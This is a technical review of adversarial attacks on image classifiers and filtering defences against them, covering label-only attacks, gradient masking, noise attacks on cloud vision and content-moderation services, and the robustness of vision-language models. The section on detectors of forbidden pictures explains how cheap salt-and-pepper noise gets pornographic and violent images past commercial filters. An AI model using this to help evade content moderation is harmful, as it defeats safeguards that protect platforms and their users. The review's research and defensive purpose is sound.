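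The gap was even wider in L0. The 2019 results appear to give L0 as a share of all values, since multiplying them by 784 gives whole numbers. If so, the new attack changed a median of 56 pixels on the Madry network, and an older gradient-based attack changed 179. In Schott and colleagues' tests, plain salt-and-pepper noise had needed 13.5 pixels and the Pointwise Attack only 4. The test pictures may have differed, but that can hardly explain such large gaps.

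The reason may lie in the network's first layer. Maini and colleagues examined their own MNIST network trained for L∞ and found many filters with a single nonzero weight. The next operation turns negative numbers into zero, so each of these filters acts as a threshold on one pixel. If the threshold is 0.3, raising a black pixel to 0.1 leaves the output at zero. The gradient is then zero too, and gives a gradient attack no information about that pixel. A speck of salt raises the pixel to 1, well above the threshold. This may also be why the Madry network tolerated fewer specks than the ordinary one.

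Gradient masking can be specific to one attack. The CIFAR-10 network trained against the L1 version of PGD kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 35.5% under salt-and-pepper noise. Its gradients were still useful to other attacks, because two other gradient-based attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Training had apparently made the network resist L1 PGD without moving its decision boundaries much further from the images.

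Defensive distillation, an early defence, masks gradients in a simpler way. It trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then removes the division when the network is in use. Suppose the temperature is 20 and the divided logits of two labels differ by 5. Without the division, the logits differ by 100, and the less likely label has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In single-precision arithmetic, the other probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0, so FGSM, which uses the gradient's sign, leaves the image unchanged.

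Defensive distillation at first seemed to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Attacks that used the logits directly, before the softmax, restored it to almost 100%. Brendel and colleagues showed the same weakness using only labels. FGSM failed on their distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack found perturbations with a median L2 size of about 1.8 on MNIST, compared with 1.7 for the undistilled network. On CIFAR-10, the median was about 0.20 for the distilled network and 0.13 for the undistilled one.

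Noise is a crude check for gradient masking. The uniform noise needed to fool ResNet-50 was at least 200 times as large as the gradient-based perturbations, so a faulty attack could overestimate the distance to the decision boundary a hundredfold and still look better than noise. Noise can miss a problem even on small images, as it did with one of Maini and colleagues' MNIST networks, which was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations together. The network's accuracy was 90.6% under salt-and-pepper noise and 66.5% under the L1 version of PGD, which is the expected order, but the Pointwise Attack reduced it to 45.4%. If noise beats a gradient attack, that is strong evidence of a faulty evaluation, but the opposite result is almost no evidence of a sound one, so a tester with enough queries should also run the Boundary or Pointwise Attack.

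### Newer label-only attacks and robust networks

The Boundary Attack is now mainly of historical interest, because later methods extract more information from each query. HopSkipJump samples random perturbations around a point on the boundary and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Sign-OPT typically tries 200 random changes to its current direction, records only whether each one shortens the distance to the boundary, and combines the results.

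RayS searches only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, reverses the movement in whole sections of the picture, and keeps a reversal if the boundary comes closer, then repeats this with smaller and smaller sections. RayS in effect guesses the signs that FGSM reads from the gradient, and not every guess has to be right. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* cites earlier work reporting that the correct signs for the largest 20–30% of gradients are enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

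*Contract And Conquer* (2026) still treats HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT as competitive benchmarks. In its ImageNet tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on every picture with about 500 queries, against both a ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer. This success rate is unsurprising because the attack starts from a picture that the classifier already mislabels.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked adversarially trained ImageNet networks using 5,000 pictures and strictly limited each perturbation to 4/255 (about 0.016) in L∞. The label-only attack was SignFlip, which shrinks a perturbation step by step and reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, keeping changes that preserve the wrong label. Square, a score-based attack, changes random square patches. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the network. The table shows success rates.

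| Network | SignFlip, 1,000 queries | Square, 1,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.4% | 8.6% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 1.7% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

The two ResNets use a defence from 2020. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are much larger networks that were also trained with extensive data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Better training lowered the success rates of all three attacks, and SignFlip's fell by the largest proportion. AutoAttack's success rate was 10 or 11 times SignFlip's on the ResNets and 16 to 18 times on the larger networks.

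AutoAttack found a harmful perturbation within the same limit for about a quarter of the pictures, so a success rate below 2% doesn't mean that such perturbations are rare. A thousand queries is also a small budget compared with the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack needed to converge on an undefended ResNet-50. Attacks did better the more information they had, so the order of the results gives no sign of masking.

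Djilani and colleagues didn't test plain noise, but it would have little chance of succeeding within their L∞ limit. On an undefended ResNet-50, uniform noise reached the decision boundary at a median L∞ size of 0.318, about 20 times that limit.

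## What the attacks achieve on online services and on current models

Random noise achieves little against a research network when testers cap the amount of noise. Online services have no such cap, so anyone can upload a photograph with a third of its values turned black or white. In tests from 2017 and 2019, the salt-and-pepper attack succeeded on almost everything the testers tried.

### Google's Cloud Vision service

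Hosseini and colleagues ran their test on 7 April 2017 through the demonstration website for Google's service. They uploaded each picture without noise and recorded the answer. Then they uploaded it with salt-and-pepper noise at 5% density and raised the density by 5 percentage points at a time until the attack succeeded.

They counted an attack as successful only if none of the labels for the noisy picture related to the original content, so changing the top label was not enough. For pictures of faces, the service had to find no face.

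| Pictures | Number | Density needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 14.25% |
| Faces, half women and half men | 40 | 23.8% |

By a noise density of 35%, the attack had succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs. At that density, the service found no text in a picture of writing, although the words were still easy to read. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

The noise density rose in steps of 5%, so the average of 14.25% corresponds to 2.85 noisy uploads per photograph. A photograph that would have lost its labels at 11% was recorded as 15%, so the true average is probably two or three percentage points lower. The paper's formula draws noise separately for each colour value. If the program did the same, a density of 14.25% altered about 37% of the pixels, and 35% altered about 73%.

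Hosseini and colleagues describe the objects in the noisy pictures as easily recognisable and argue that human vision smooths out fine noise, but they report no test with observers. They also decided for themselves which labels counted as unrelated. The teapot that became "Biology" at 10% noise is a clear case, but the gazelle photograph is less clear. At 10% noise the service returned "Ecosystem" at 84%, followed by "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". It no longer identified the animal, but "Ecosystem" could be a fair label for a gazelle in the wild.

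### Detectors of forbidden pictures

Websites also pay for detectors that flag pictures they don't want to publish. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested such detectors from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians, and resized them to 224 × 224 pixels. For each detector, they kept only the pictures that it flagged correctly without noise:

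| Company | Pornography | Violence | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 | 32 | 45 |
| Google | 90 | 30 | not tested |
| Alibaba | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Azure | 54 | not tested | not tested |
| AWS | 84 | not tested | 57 |

An attack succeeded only if it reversed the detector's result, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" didn't count. Salt-and-pepper noise succeeded 100% of the time in all eleven cases, but some of the samples were small. Google's detector had flagged only 30 violent pictures, and 30 successes out of 30 are consistent with a true success rate of just over 90%.

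For each picture, Li, Ji and colleagues raised the noise density within the range 0.05 to 0.5 until the attack worked. A density of 0.10 was enough for every pornographic picture against the detectors of Google, AWS and Azure, but those of Baidu and Alibaba required a higher density.

These attacks cost very little. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the 385 uploads that Hosseini and colleagues needed for their 100 photographs would have cost about 58 cents. An attacker can also skip the search by choosing a noise density that nearly always works and uploading the picture once.

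The drawback is poor picture quality. Li, Ji and colleagues measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the mean squared distance on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared distance), for values between 0 and 1.

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio is better, and the paper gives 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range for acceptable pictures. Salt-and-pepper noise of density p has a mean squared distance between p/4 and p/2, so even the lowest density tested, 0.05, gives only 16 to 19 decibels, and none of the salt-and-pepper pictures was acceptable by this measure.

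They also developed attacks that use the detector's confidence score to pick which pixels to change. One of these fooled Baidu's detector on every violent picture and changed only 38 pixels on average. However, it needs the score and used a median of 150 queries.

### Vision transformers stored at 8-bit precision

An attacker may have a copy of a model and still be unable to compute gradients. Parekh and colleagues compressed vision transformers using quantisation, which multiplies each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to an 8-bit whole number. This reduced their largest model from 331 to 89 megabytes, but PyTorch, the software they used, can't pass gradients through a model in this form.

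The tests used three attacks that work without gradients: salt-and-pepper noise, blended uniform noise, and rotating and shifting the picture. The transformers withstood rotation and shifting. The 8-bit models were more vulnerable to the attacks than the full-precision originals.

Parekh and colleagues also tested whether pictures made to fool the original model would fool the 8-bit version, and vice versa. They found that pictures made on the 8-bit version worked better on the original than the reverse. They suggest that quantisation makes a model more robust, so an attack strong enough to fool the 8-bit version also fools the original.

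This could explain the direction of transfer, but it contradicts the other finding, that the 8-bit models are more vulnerable. Suppose the 8-bit model changes its label at a noise density of 0.20 and the original at 0.15. A picture made by attacking the 8-bit model then has enough noise to fool both, while one made by attacking the original fools only the original. If the 8-bit models instead changed their labels at lower densities than the originals, transfer should work better in the opposite direction.

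One possible cause of the contradiction is how the paper counts successes. It defines the success rate as the number of attacks that make the model misclassify, and doesn't say whether this excludes pictures the model already misclassified. The 8-bit models were slightly less accurate to begin with, so including those pictures would raise their success rate even if they tolerated noise equally well. Comparing the noise sizes needed on the two versions would settle the question, but the paper reports only success rates.

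Transfer rates are also hard to interpret for an attack that stops at the first changed label, because the resulting picture lies just beyond the decision boundary. Rounding the weights moves the boundary slightly, which can put the picture back on the original side. A little extra noise would probably have improved transfer in both directions.

### What a success rate means without a noise limit

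If the noise has no limit, a 100% success rate can mean either that the classifier is fragile or that the noise was enormous.

The detector study shows how much information the missing limit removes. Li, Ji and colleagues also ran an attack that changed at most 2,000 pixels, about 4% of the picture, in the area showing a person. These are the success rates of the two attacks on pornography:

| Detector | Salt-and-pepper, raised until it worked | At most 2,000 pixels changed |
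|---|---|---|
| Azure | 100% | 91% |
| Google | 100% | 59% |
| AWS | 100% | 50% |
| Baidu | 100% | 13% |
| Alibaba | 100% | 12% |

Without a tight limit, the five detectors look equally bad. With one, they differ greatly.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because the blended attack fails mainly on pictures that share the model's label for pure noise. If a model labels pure noise "bottle", a 95% success rate might mean only that 5% of the test pictures were bottles. The same applies to Parekh and colleagues' comparison of 8-bit and original models, unless they set a limit that the paper doesn't mention.

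Success rates can be compared without a limit on L2 or L∞ if the strength of the alterations is fixed in advance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, testing 36 classifiers on the same altered pictures and counting only those that each classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. Averaged over six types of alteration, including random perturbation, the lowest success rate was 10.3%, against DINOv2-G, a large network that learned from pictures without labels.

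### Is visible noise a serious threat?

Hosseini and colleagues consider random noise a more serious practical threat than carefully computed perturbations. Their attacker knew nothing about Google's algorithm, its training data or even the list of possible labels. Noise also occurs without an attacker, and they suggest a driverless car might misidentify objects in the rain.

The objection to these attacks is that their noise is large and plainly visible. Li, Ji and colleagues report that their simple attacks succeed more often than their search-based attacks but produce worse pictures. Parekh and colleagues call the attacks they had to use on 8-bit models "less-effective" than gradient-based attacks.

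Which view is right depends on whether the attacker has to hide the alteration. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter only needs other people to recognise what it shows, so visible noise matters little. A politician's face stays recognisable under heavy noise, and Li, Ji and colleagues found that politicians were easy to identify even in portraits reduced to pure black and white. But a visibly noisy picture is useless if a person will inspect it for tampering, or if the attacker wants it to pass as an ordinary photograph.

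A service can also look for visible noise, and Hosseini and colleagues themselves found that a noise filter restored most of the labels. The strongest reason to doubt that noise is still a serious threat is that the attacks depended on models that handled noise badly, and many newer models handle it much better.

### Noise and current models

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture together with a question and answer in words. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) measured how well ten of them answer questions about spatial and physical relations as the picture becomes grainier. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them in *Geometric Parrots* (2026):

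| Model | No grain | Strength 15 | Strength 25 | Strength 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.3 | 40.1 | 39.1 |

Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop of the ten models, 6.1 percentage points. The grain strength is presumably a standard deviation on the 0–255 scale. If so, the strongest grain has an L2 norm of about 61 on a mid-grey 224 × 224 image, the same as salt-and-pepper noise at 10% density.

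In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested salt-and-pepper noise on 1%, 4% and 8% of pixels. Their main comparison covers nine open models, with 869 questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning. They applied 42 distortions at three strengths and list the five most harmful for each model. Salt-and-pepper noise appears in none of the MMBench lists. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth most harmful distortion at high strength lowered the score by 5.7 points, so salt-and-pepper noise on 8% of pixels lowered it by at most that much. For the other eight models, the corresponding limits are between about 6 and 13 points. Crude enlargement of the picture lowered scores by 26 to 34 points.

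The noise in these tests was nearly as strong as the noise that defeated the older services. Converted to the same mid-grey picture, the sizes are:

| Test | Noise | L2 size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | salt-and-pepper, 14.25% on average | 73 | no related labels left |
| Li, Ji and colleagues | salt-and-pepper, 10% | 61 | all flagged pornography passed three detectors |
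| *Geometric Parrots* | grain of strength 40 | 61 | accuracy fell by 0.1 to 6.1 points |
| Saxena and colleagues | salt-and-pepper, 8% | 55 | accuracy fell by at most 13 points |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. There are three further reasons to expect an attack to do better than the last two rows suggest.

First, a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A small loss under noise is therefore weaker evidence of robustness on MMMU-Pro. Having the picture raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy there by 7.1 points, and 8% salt-and-pepper noise lowered it by 2.2 points, almost a third of that gain.

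The drop in accuracy also understates how many answers changed, because noise turns some wrong answers into right ones. Averaged over all distortions at high strength, 6.3% of MMBench answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 4.5 points, although an attacker would count the full 6.3%.

Saxena and colleagues used one fixed noise pattern for each picture and noise strength, whereas the salt-and-pepper attack tries hundreds of patterns and succeeds if any one of them works.

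Noise still affects other recent models too. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common distortions but more affected by others, including uniform and impulse noise. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise noticeably reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures and captions, starting at the third of five standard strengths. The paper leaves out the fifth strength because the noise often hides the object.

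Larger training sets and larger models both seem to help. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to their average success rates. It falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training pictures, from about 36% at 1.2 million to about 23% at 22 billion. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the rate by 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the first figure partly reflects size. Both figures cover all six types of alteration. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, a successor to DINOv2, did best among the compared networks on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of distorted ImageNet pictures.

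Some of this progress may come from training on similar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images and easily found noisy and blurred ones that resemble those in ImageNet-C. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on such data could handle an unfamiliar kind of noise. The model still resists salt-and-pepper noise, so the reason for its resistance makes no difference to an attacker who uses that noise.

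### Comparison with people

In 2018 people were still clearly better than networks at recognising distorted images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of distortion, in 82,880 trials. People did better on nearly all of them, and uniform noise produced one of the larger gaps. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

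*LAION-C* reports that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. Its 19 participants had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, up from 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments. The pictures had six kinds of artificial distortion, such as mosaics and overlapping shapes. The results show that people no longer have a general advantage on distorted pictures, but the gap could be different for salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, which the paper did not test.

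Human results could also supply the noise limit that attack studies often lack. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure how difficult a distortion is by how far it lowers human accuracy. They first convert each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), then compute

score = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without.

Suppose people recognise 95% of clean pictures and 80% of noisy ones, and the logits for clean pictures have a standard deviation of 0.5. The logits of the two accuracies are 2.94 and 1.39, so the score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. If accuracy on noisy pictures fell to 50%, the score would be −5.9. The score puts the effects of uniform noise, blur and loss of contrast on one scale.

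Xu and colleagues applied the score to 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four participants for each. People did no better than chance in 11 of the combinations. A changed label under those conditions isn't an error, so a tester could set the permitted noise well below the level at which people do no better than chance.

Neither of these datasets has comparable human data for salt-and-pepper noise. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks, but not people, on this noise. Based on informal comparisons, they expected people to do about as well as with uniform noise. The claim that a person can still recognise a picture at a density of 14% or 35% therefore rests mainly on the judgement of the researchers who made the attacks.

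### Training on one noise

A developer can also train a classifier on noisy pictures. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. The network trained on uniform noise did better than people on uniform noise. The one trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level on uniform noise (about 6% with 16 categories), although the two noises look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise didn't protect against salt-and-pepper noise either.

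The networks may have learned shortcuts that work against only one type of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore pure black and white and rely on the other pixels. That doesn't help with uniform noise, which alters every pixel slightly. To cope with uniform noise, a network has to average over neighbouring pixels, and a few black or white pixels can badly distort an average.

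In the experiment, Geirhos and colleagues turned the pictures grey and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Reducing the contrast leaves room for changes of up to 0.35 in either direction without clipping, but a network trained only on high-contrast pictures could have failed partly because of the low contrast.

Training on one kind of noise sometimes protects against another. Training on Gaussian noise greatly improved how Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 handled salt-and-pepper noise. Gaussian noise alters every pixel, as uniform noise does, so that property alone can't explain why Geirhos and colleagues got a different result. Ford and colleagues used five moderate strengths and a different network, while Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested with densities of up to 95%.

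The training schedule can also affect how well a network handles noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) adds noise at regular intervals during training. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an interval of 10 gave strong results on Gaussian noise but worse results on impulse noise. The main experiments used an interval of 5, chosen for accuracy on clean pictures.

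## How median and morphological filters act on the two noises

Unlike training on noisy pictures, filtering each picture before classification doesn't change the classifier, so even a customer of an online service can do it. Median and morphological filters suit salt-and-pepper noise because they rank nearby values by size, and black and white specks fall at the two ends of the ranking. These filters remove much less blended noise, which changes every value moderately.

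### The median filter

A median filter replaces each pixel by the middle value of those in a small window around it. In a 3 × 3 window, that is the fifth of nine values in order of size. Suppose noise has hit three pixels in a nearly flat grey area, including the one in the centre:

```
0.52   0.50   0
0.49   0      0.51
0.48   1      0.53
```

Sorted, the values are 0, 0, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 1. The median is the fifth value, 0.50, so the filter changes the centre pixel from black back to grey. The mean is lower, at 0.45, because the window has two black specks and only one white one. The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so a black speck affects it no more than a slightly dark pixel would.

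The window then moves to the next pixel, and the filter again uses the unfiltered values. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) mirror the picture to fill in missing neighbours at the border. They note that the filter is particularly good at removing sparse black and white pixels while preserving edges.

On a flat grey area, the filter fails only when five or more of the nine pixels are salt, or five or more are pepper. Each pixel is salt with probability p/2 and pepper with the same probability, so the share of pixels left black or white is

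2 × [C(9,5)(p/2)⁵(1 − p/2)⁴ + … + C(9,9)(p/2)⁹],

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of nine. A 5 × 5 window fails only with 13 or more specks of one kind among its 25 pixels.

| Density p | Left black or white, 3 × 3 | Left black or white, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.25% | 0.04% | less than 0.000001% |
| 35% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% |

The first density is the average needed to fool Google's service in 2017, and the second is the level by which the service had failed on every photograph. On a 224 × 224 pixel picture of a single flat colour, a 3 × 3 median filter would leave about 18 specks at the lower density and about 1,100 at the higher one.

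Median filtering works less well at edges. A pixel just on the dark side of a straight edge has three light pixels in its window, so two white specks among the other six are enough to give it a light value. At a density of 14.25%, about 5% of such pixels get a value from the wrong side of the edge, and at 35% about 19% do. The filtered picture therefore has ragged outlines, although its surfaces are clean.

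Applying the median filter repeatedly removes more specks but also more of the picture. In *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2019) ran a 5 × 5 median filter repeatedly over a heavily contaminated photograph. One pass removed about 50% of the noise and two removed about 90%. Picture quality rose over the first few passes, then fell as the image became blocky and blurred. Images with denser noise needed more passes to reach their best quality.

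A filter can also use the pixels that salt-and-pepper noise leaves untouched. Liang and colleagues describe "switching" filters, which first locate the contaminated pixels and then estimate each one from similar pixels nearby. A filter that ignored every pure black or white value would lack information only where all nine pixels in the window were specks, which at a density of 35% happens about once in 13,000 windows. Locating the specks is harder when the picture contains black or white areas of its own. The network that Liang and colleagues trained to remove the noise, which alternates median filtering with learned filters, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 37.3 decibels at 50% density. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the remaining error would have an L2 size of about 5, compared with at least 137 before cleaning.

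### Opening and closing

Morphological filters replace each pixel with the smallest or largest value in its window, rather than the median. Erosion uses the smallest value and dilation uses the largest. *Binary Morphological Neural Network* (2022) compares both to a convolution, the weighted sum that image networks compute over small windows, with a minimum or maximum in place of the sum. In a colour image, erosion takes the minimum separately in each channel (*Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, 2024).

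Opening is erosion followed by dilation, and it removes bright spots smaller than the window. Closing is dilation followed by erosion, and it removes small dark spots. Since salt-and-pepper noise contains both, a filter for it has to do one after the other. Here a 3 × 3 opening and then a 3 × 3 closing clean a grey area with one white speck (o) and one black speck (#):

```
noisy     erosion   dilation  dilation  erosion
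.......   .......   .......   .......   .......
.......   ...###.   .......   .......   .......
.o..#..   ...###.   ....#..   .......   .......
.......   ...###.   .......   .......   .......
.......   .......   .......   .......   .......
```

The first erosion deletes the white speck, because every window around it contains a grey pixel, but it also spreads the black speck over nine pixels. The first dilation completes the opening by shrinking the black square back to a single speck. The second dilation deletes this speck, and the last erosion leaves the image unchanged.

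This works only while the specks are far apart. A single black pixel is enough to make the minimum of its window black, whereas the median needs five. When several black squares join up, the dilation can no longer separate them:

```
noisy      erosion    opening    closing    median
........   ........   ........   ........   ........
........   .######.   ........   ........   ........
..#..#..   .######.   ..####..   ..####..   ........
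........   .######.   ..####..   ..####..   ........
........   .######.   ..####..   ..####..   ........
..#..#..   .######.   ..####..   ..####..   ........
........   .######.   ........   ........   ........
........   ........   ........   ........   ........
```

Four specks have become a black square of 16 pixels. The closing can't remove the square because it is larger than the window. The median filter removes all four specks in one pass, since no 3 × 3 window contains more than one. Starting with the closing would have removed the black specks, but it would have turned four white specks in the same positions into a white square.

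Such accidents are common at the densities that attacks use. These are the shares of a flat grey area that are black at each stage of a 3 × 3 opening:

| Density p | Before filtering | After erosion | After the whole opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.25% | 7.1% | 49% | 12% |
| 35% | 17.5% | 82% | 45% |

At both densities, the opening removes nearly all the salt but leaves more black than there was to begin with. The closing then removes only black patches too small or too thin to contain a 3 × 3 square. At a density of 35%, nearly half the area is black after the opening, so much of the damage remains after the closing. A 3 × 3 median would leave only 1.1% of the area black and 1.1% white. Opening and closing are therefore useful at densities of a few per cent, while the median works at much higher densities.

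### Why blended noise is harder to remove

Blended noise changes every pixel, so a filter has to estimate the original values from noisy ones. On a mid-grey area with blending weight ε, the nine values in a window spread evenly over a range of width ε. Each value has a variance of ε²/12, and their median has a variance of ε²/44, so the typical error falls only by about half. Their mean has a variance of ε²/108, which cuts the typical error to a third. The median is useful for discarding extreme values, but uniform noise has no outliers.

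At equal L2 size, a median filter removes far more of the salt-and-pepper noise than of the blended uniform noise. On the mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a blend at ε = 0.32 has an L2 size of about 36. A 3 × 3 median filter reduces this to about 19, and a 3 × 3 average reduces it to about 12. Salt-and-pepper noise reaches an L2 size of 36 at a density of about 3.4%, and the same median filter would have only about a 2% chance of leaving any specks in the picture.

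The remaining blended noise is also coarser. Neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, so neighbouring outputs tend to err in the same direction, and the fine grain turns into soft blotches. An averaging filter leaves the total brightness of a large area unchanged, apart from its borders, so a region that the noise lightens overall stays lighter. With uniform noise on a flat grey area, the median roughly doubles the variance of that total, because it gives more weight to values near the middle of the range and less to extreme values. A classifier that relies on broad patterns of light and dark may therefore gain little from either filter.

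Neither filter restores the contrast that blending removes. At ε = 0.30, a light wall at 0.9 and a dark door at 0.1 come out of the median filter at roughly 0.78 and 0.22, so the difference between them is 70% of the original. If ε were known, dividing by 0.7 would restore the contrast, but it would also magnify the remaining noise by 43%.

Opening and closing are even worse. The minimum of nine uniform random values averages 1/10, so at ε = 0.30 an erosion darkens a mid-grey area from 0.50 to about 0.38. The dilation that follows restores only part of the lost brightness, because an opening never makes a pixel lighter.

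*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) offers a geometric view of this contrast. An ideal filter pushes a disturbed picture back towards the set of natural images, so it cancels a disturbance that lies far from that set but can't fully suppress one that lies close to it. Scattered black and white pixels almost never occur in photographs, so a filter can remove them. A loss of contrast is harder to remove because it looks like haze or poor light, which many photographs have.

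### Filtered noise on online services

After attacking Google's service, Hosseini and colleagues tested filtering. They used a weighted-average filter designed for salt-and-pepper noise, rather than a median filter, and a low-pass filter, which smooths away fine detail, for Gaussian noise. They report that after they filtered all their ImageNet and face pictures, the service returned "mostly the same outputs" as for the originals, but they give no count.

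With 10% noise in the gazelle photograph, the service no longer identified the animal. After filtering, it returned the same eight labels as for the clean photograph, with every confidence score within one percentage point of the original. Filtering raised the picture's peak signal-to-noise ratio from somewhere between 13 and 16 decibels to 33. The service also found the faces again in the example portraits and could read the text in the picture of writing, which had 35% noise before filtering.

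Li, Ji and colleagues got much more mixed results on detectors of forbidden pictures. They filtered the noisy pictures before uploading them, with either a median filter or a Gaussian filter, which is a weighted average that favours the nearest pixels. Without a filter, salt-and-pepper noise had succeeded every time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with each filter, both for salt-and-pepper noise and for Gaussian noise, which disturbs every pixel and so resembles blended noise more closely.

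| Detector | Salt-and-pepper, Gaussian filter | Salt-and-pepper, median filter | Gaussian noise, no filter | Gaussian noise, Gaussian filter | Gaussian noise, median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, pornography | 98% | 8% | 46% | 22% | 37% |
| AWS, politicians | 83% | 26% | 45% | 35% | 44% |
| Alibaba, pornography | 61% | 7% | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| Alibaba, politicians | 98% | 46% | 57% | 51% | 53% |
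| Alibaba, violence | 99% | 10% | 43% | 9% | 12% |
| Azure, pornography | 100% | 100% | 56% | 20% | 40% |
| Baidu, pornography | 100% | 90% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Baidu, politicians | 100% | 100% | 76% | 55% | 62% |
| Baidu, violence | 100% | 100% | 45% | 20% | 28% |
| Google, pornography | 100% | 100% | 54% | 38% | 43% |
| Google, violence | 63% | 61% | 56% | 13% | 18% |

For AWS and Alibaba, the median filter stopped most salt-and-pepper attacks and the Gaussian filter stopped few, as expected from the arithmetic. The Gaussian filter worked better against Gaussian noise. Averaged over the eleven rows, it reduced the attack's success rate from 44% to 25%, while the median filter reduced it to 35%.

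The success rates against Azure, Baidu and Google were high because the attack could use noise densities of up to 0.5, which was usually enough to overcome the Gaussian filter. Li, Ji and colleagues found that the noise in the pictures that still got past these companies' detectors was almost twice as dense with the filter as without it. A success rate reported without a noise limit doesn't show this increase.

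This also makes the two studies easier to reconcile. The weighted-average filter repaired pictures whose noise was just dense enough to fool the unfiltered service, and Hosseini and colleagues don't report testing denser noise with the filter in place.

Neither study tested blended noise. No published study seems to have tested opening and closing against either attack. The closest is *Evaluating and Defending Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, which uses morphological filters on handwritten digits to defend against backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone adds pictures with a small marker to the training data so that the marker controls the finished classifier's output. The filters disabled the marker without retraining and left the classifier with 96% accuracy. But a marker is a single compact patch, so this result is weak evidence of how the filters would handle specks scattered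 over an entire photograph.

### Filters and computed perturbations

Researchers have tested median filters more thoroughly on perturbations from gradient-based attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi attacked 100 correctly classified pictures from each dataset with methods that did not account for the filter. They measured how many of the attacked pictures the classifier labeled correctly after filtering. The last two rows give accuracy on clean pictures.

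| Attack | CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | ImageNet, 3 × 3 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38% | 22% | 33% |
| BIM | 56% | 28% | 41% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| No attack, filtered | 89.3% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| No attack, unfiltered | 94.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The figures for the L0 and L2 attacks are for one choice of target label. The filter works well against the L0 attack, which changes a few pixels drastically, and poorly against FGSM and BIM, which change nearly every pixel. Salt-and-pepper and blended noise differ in the same way.

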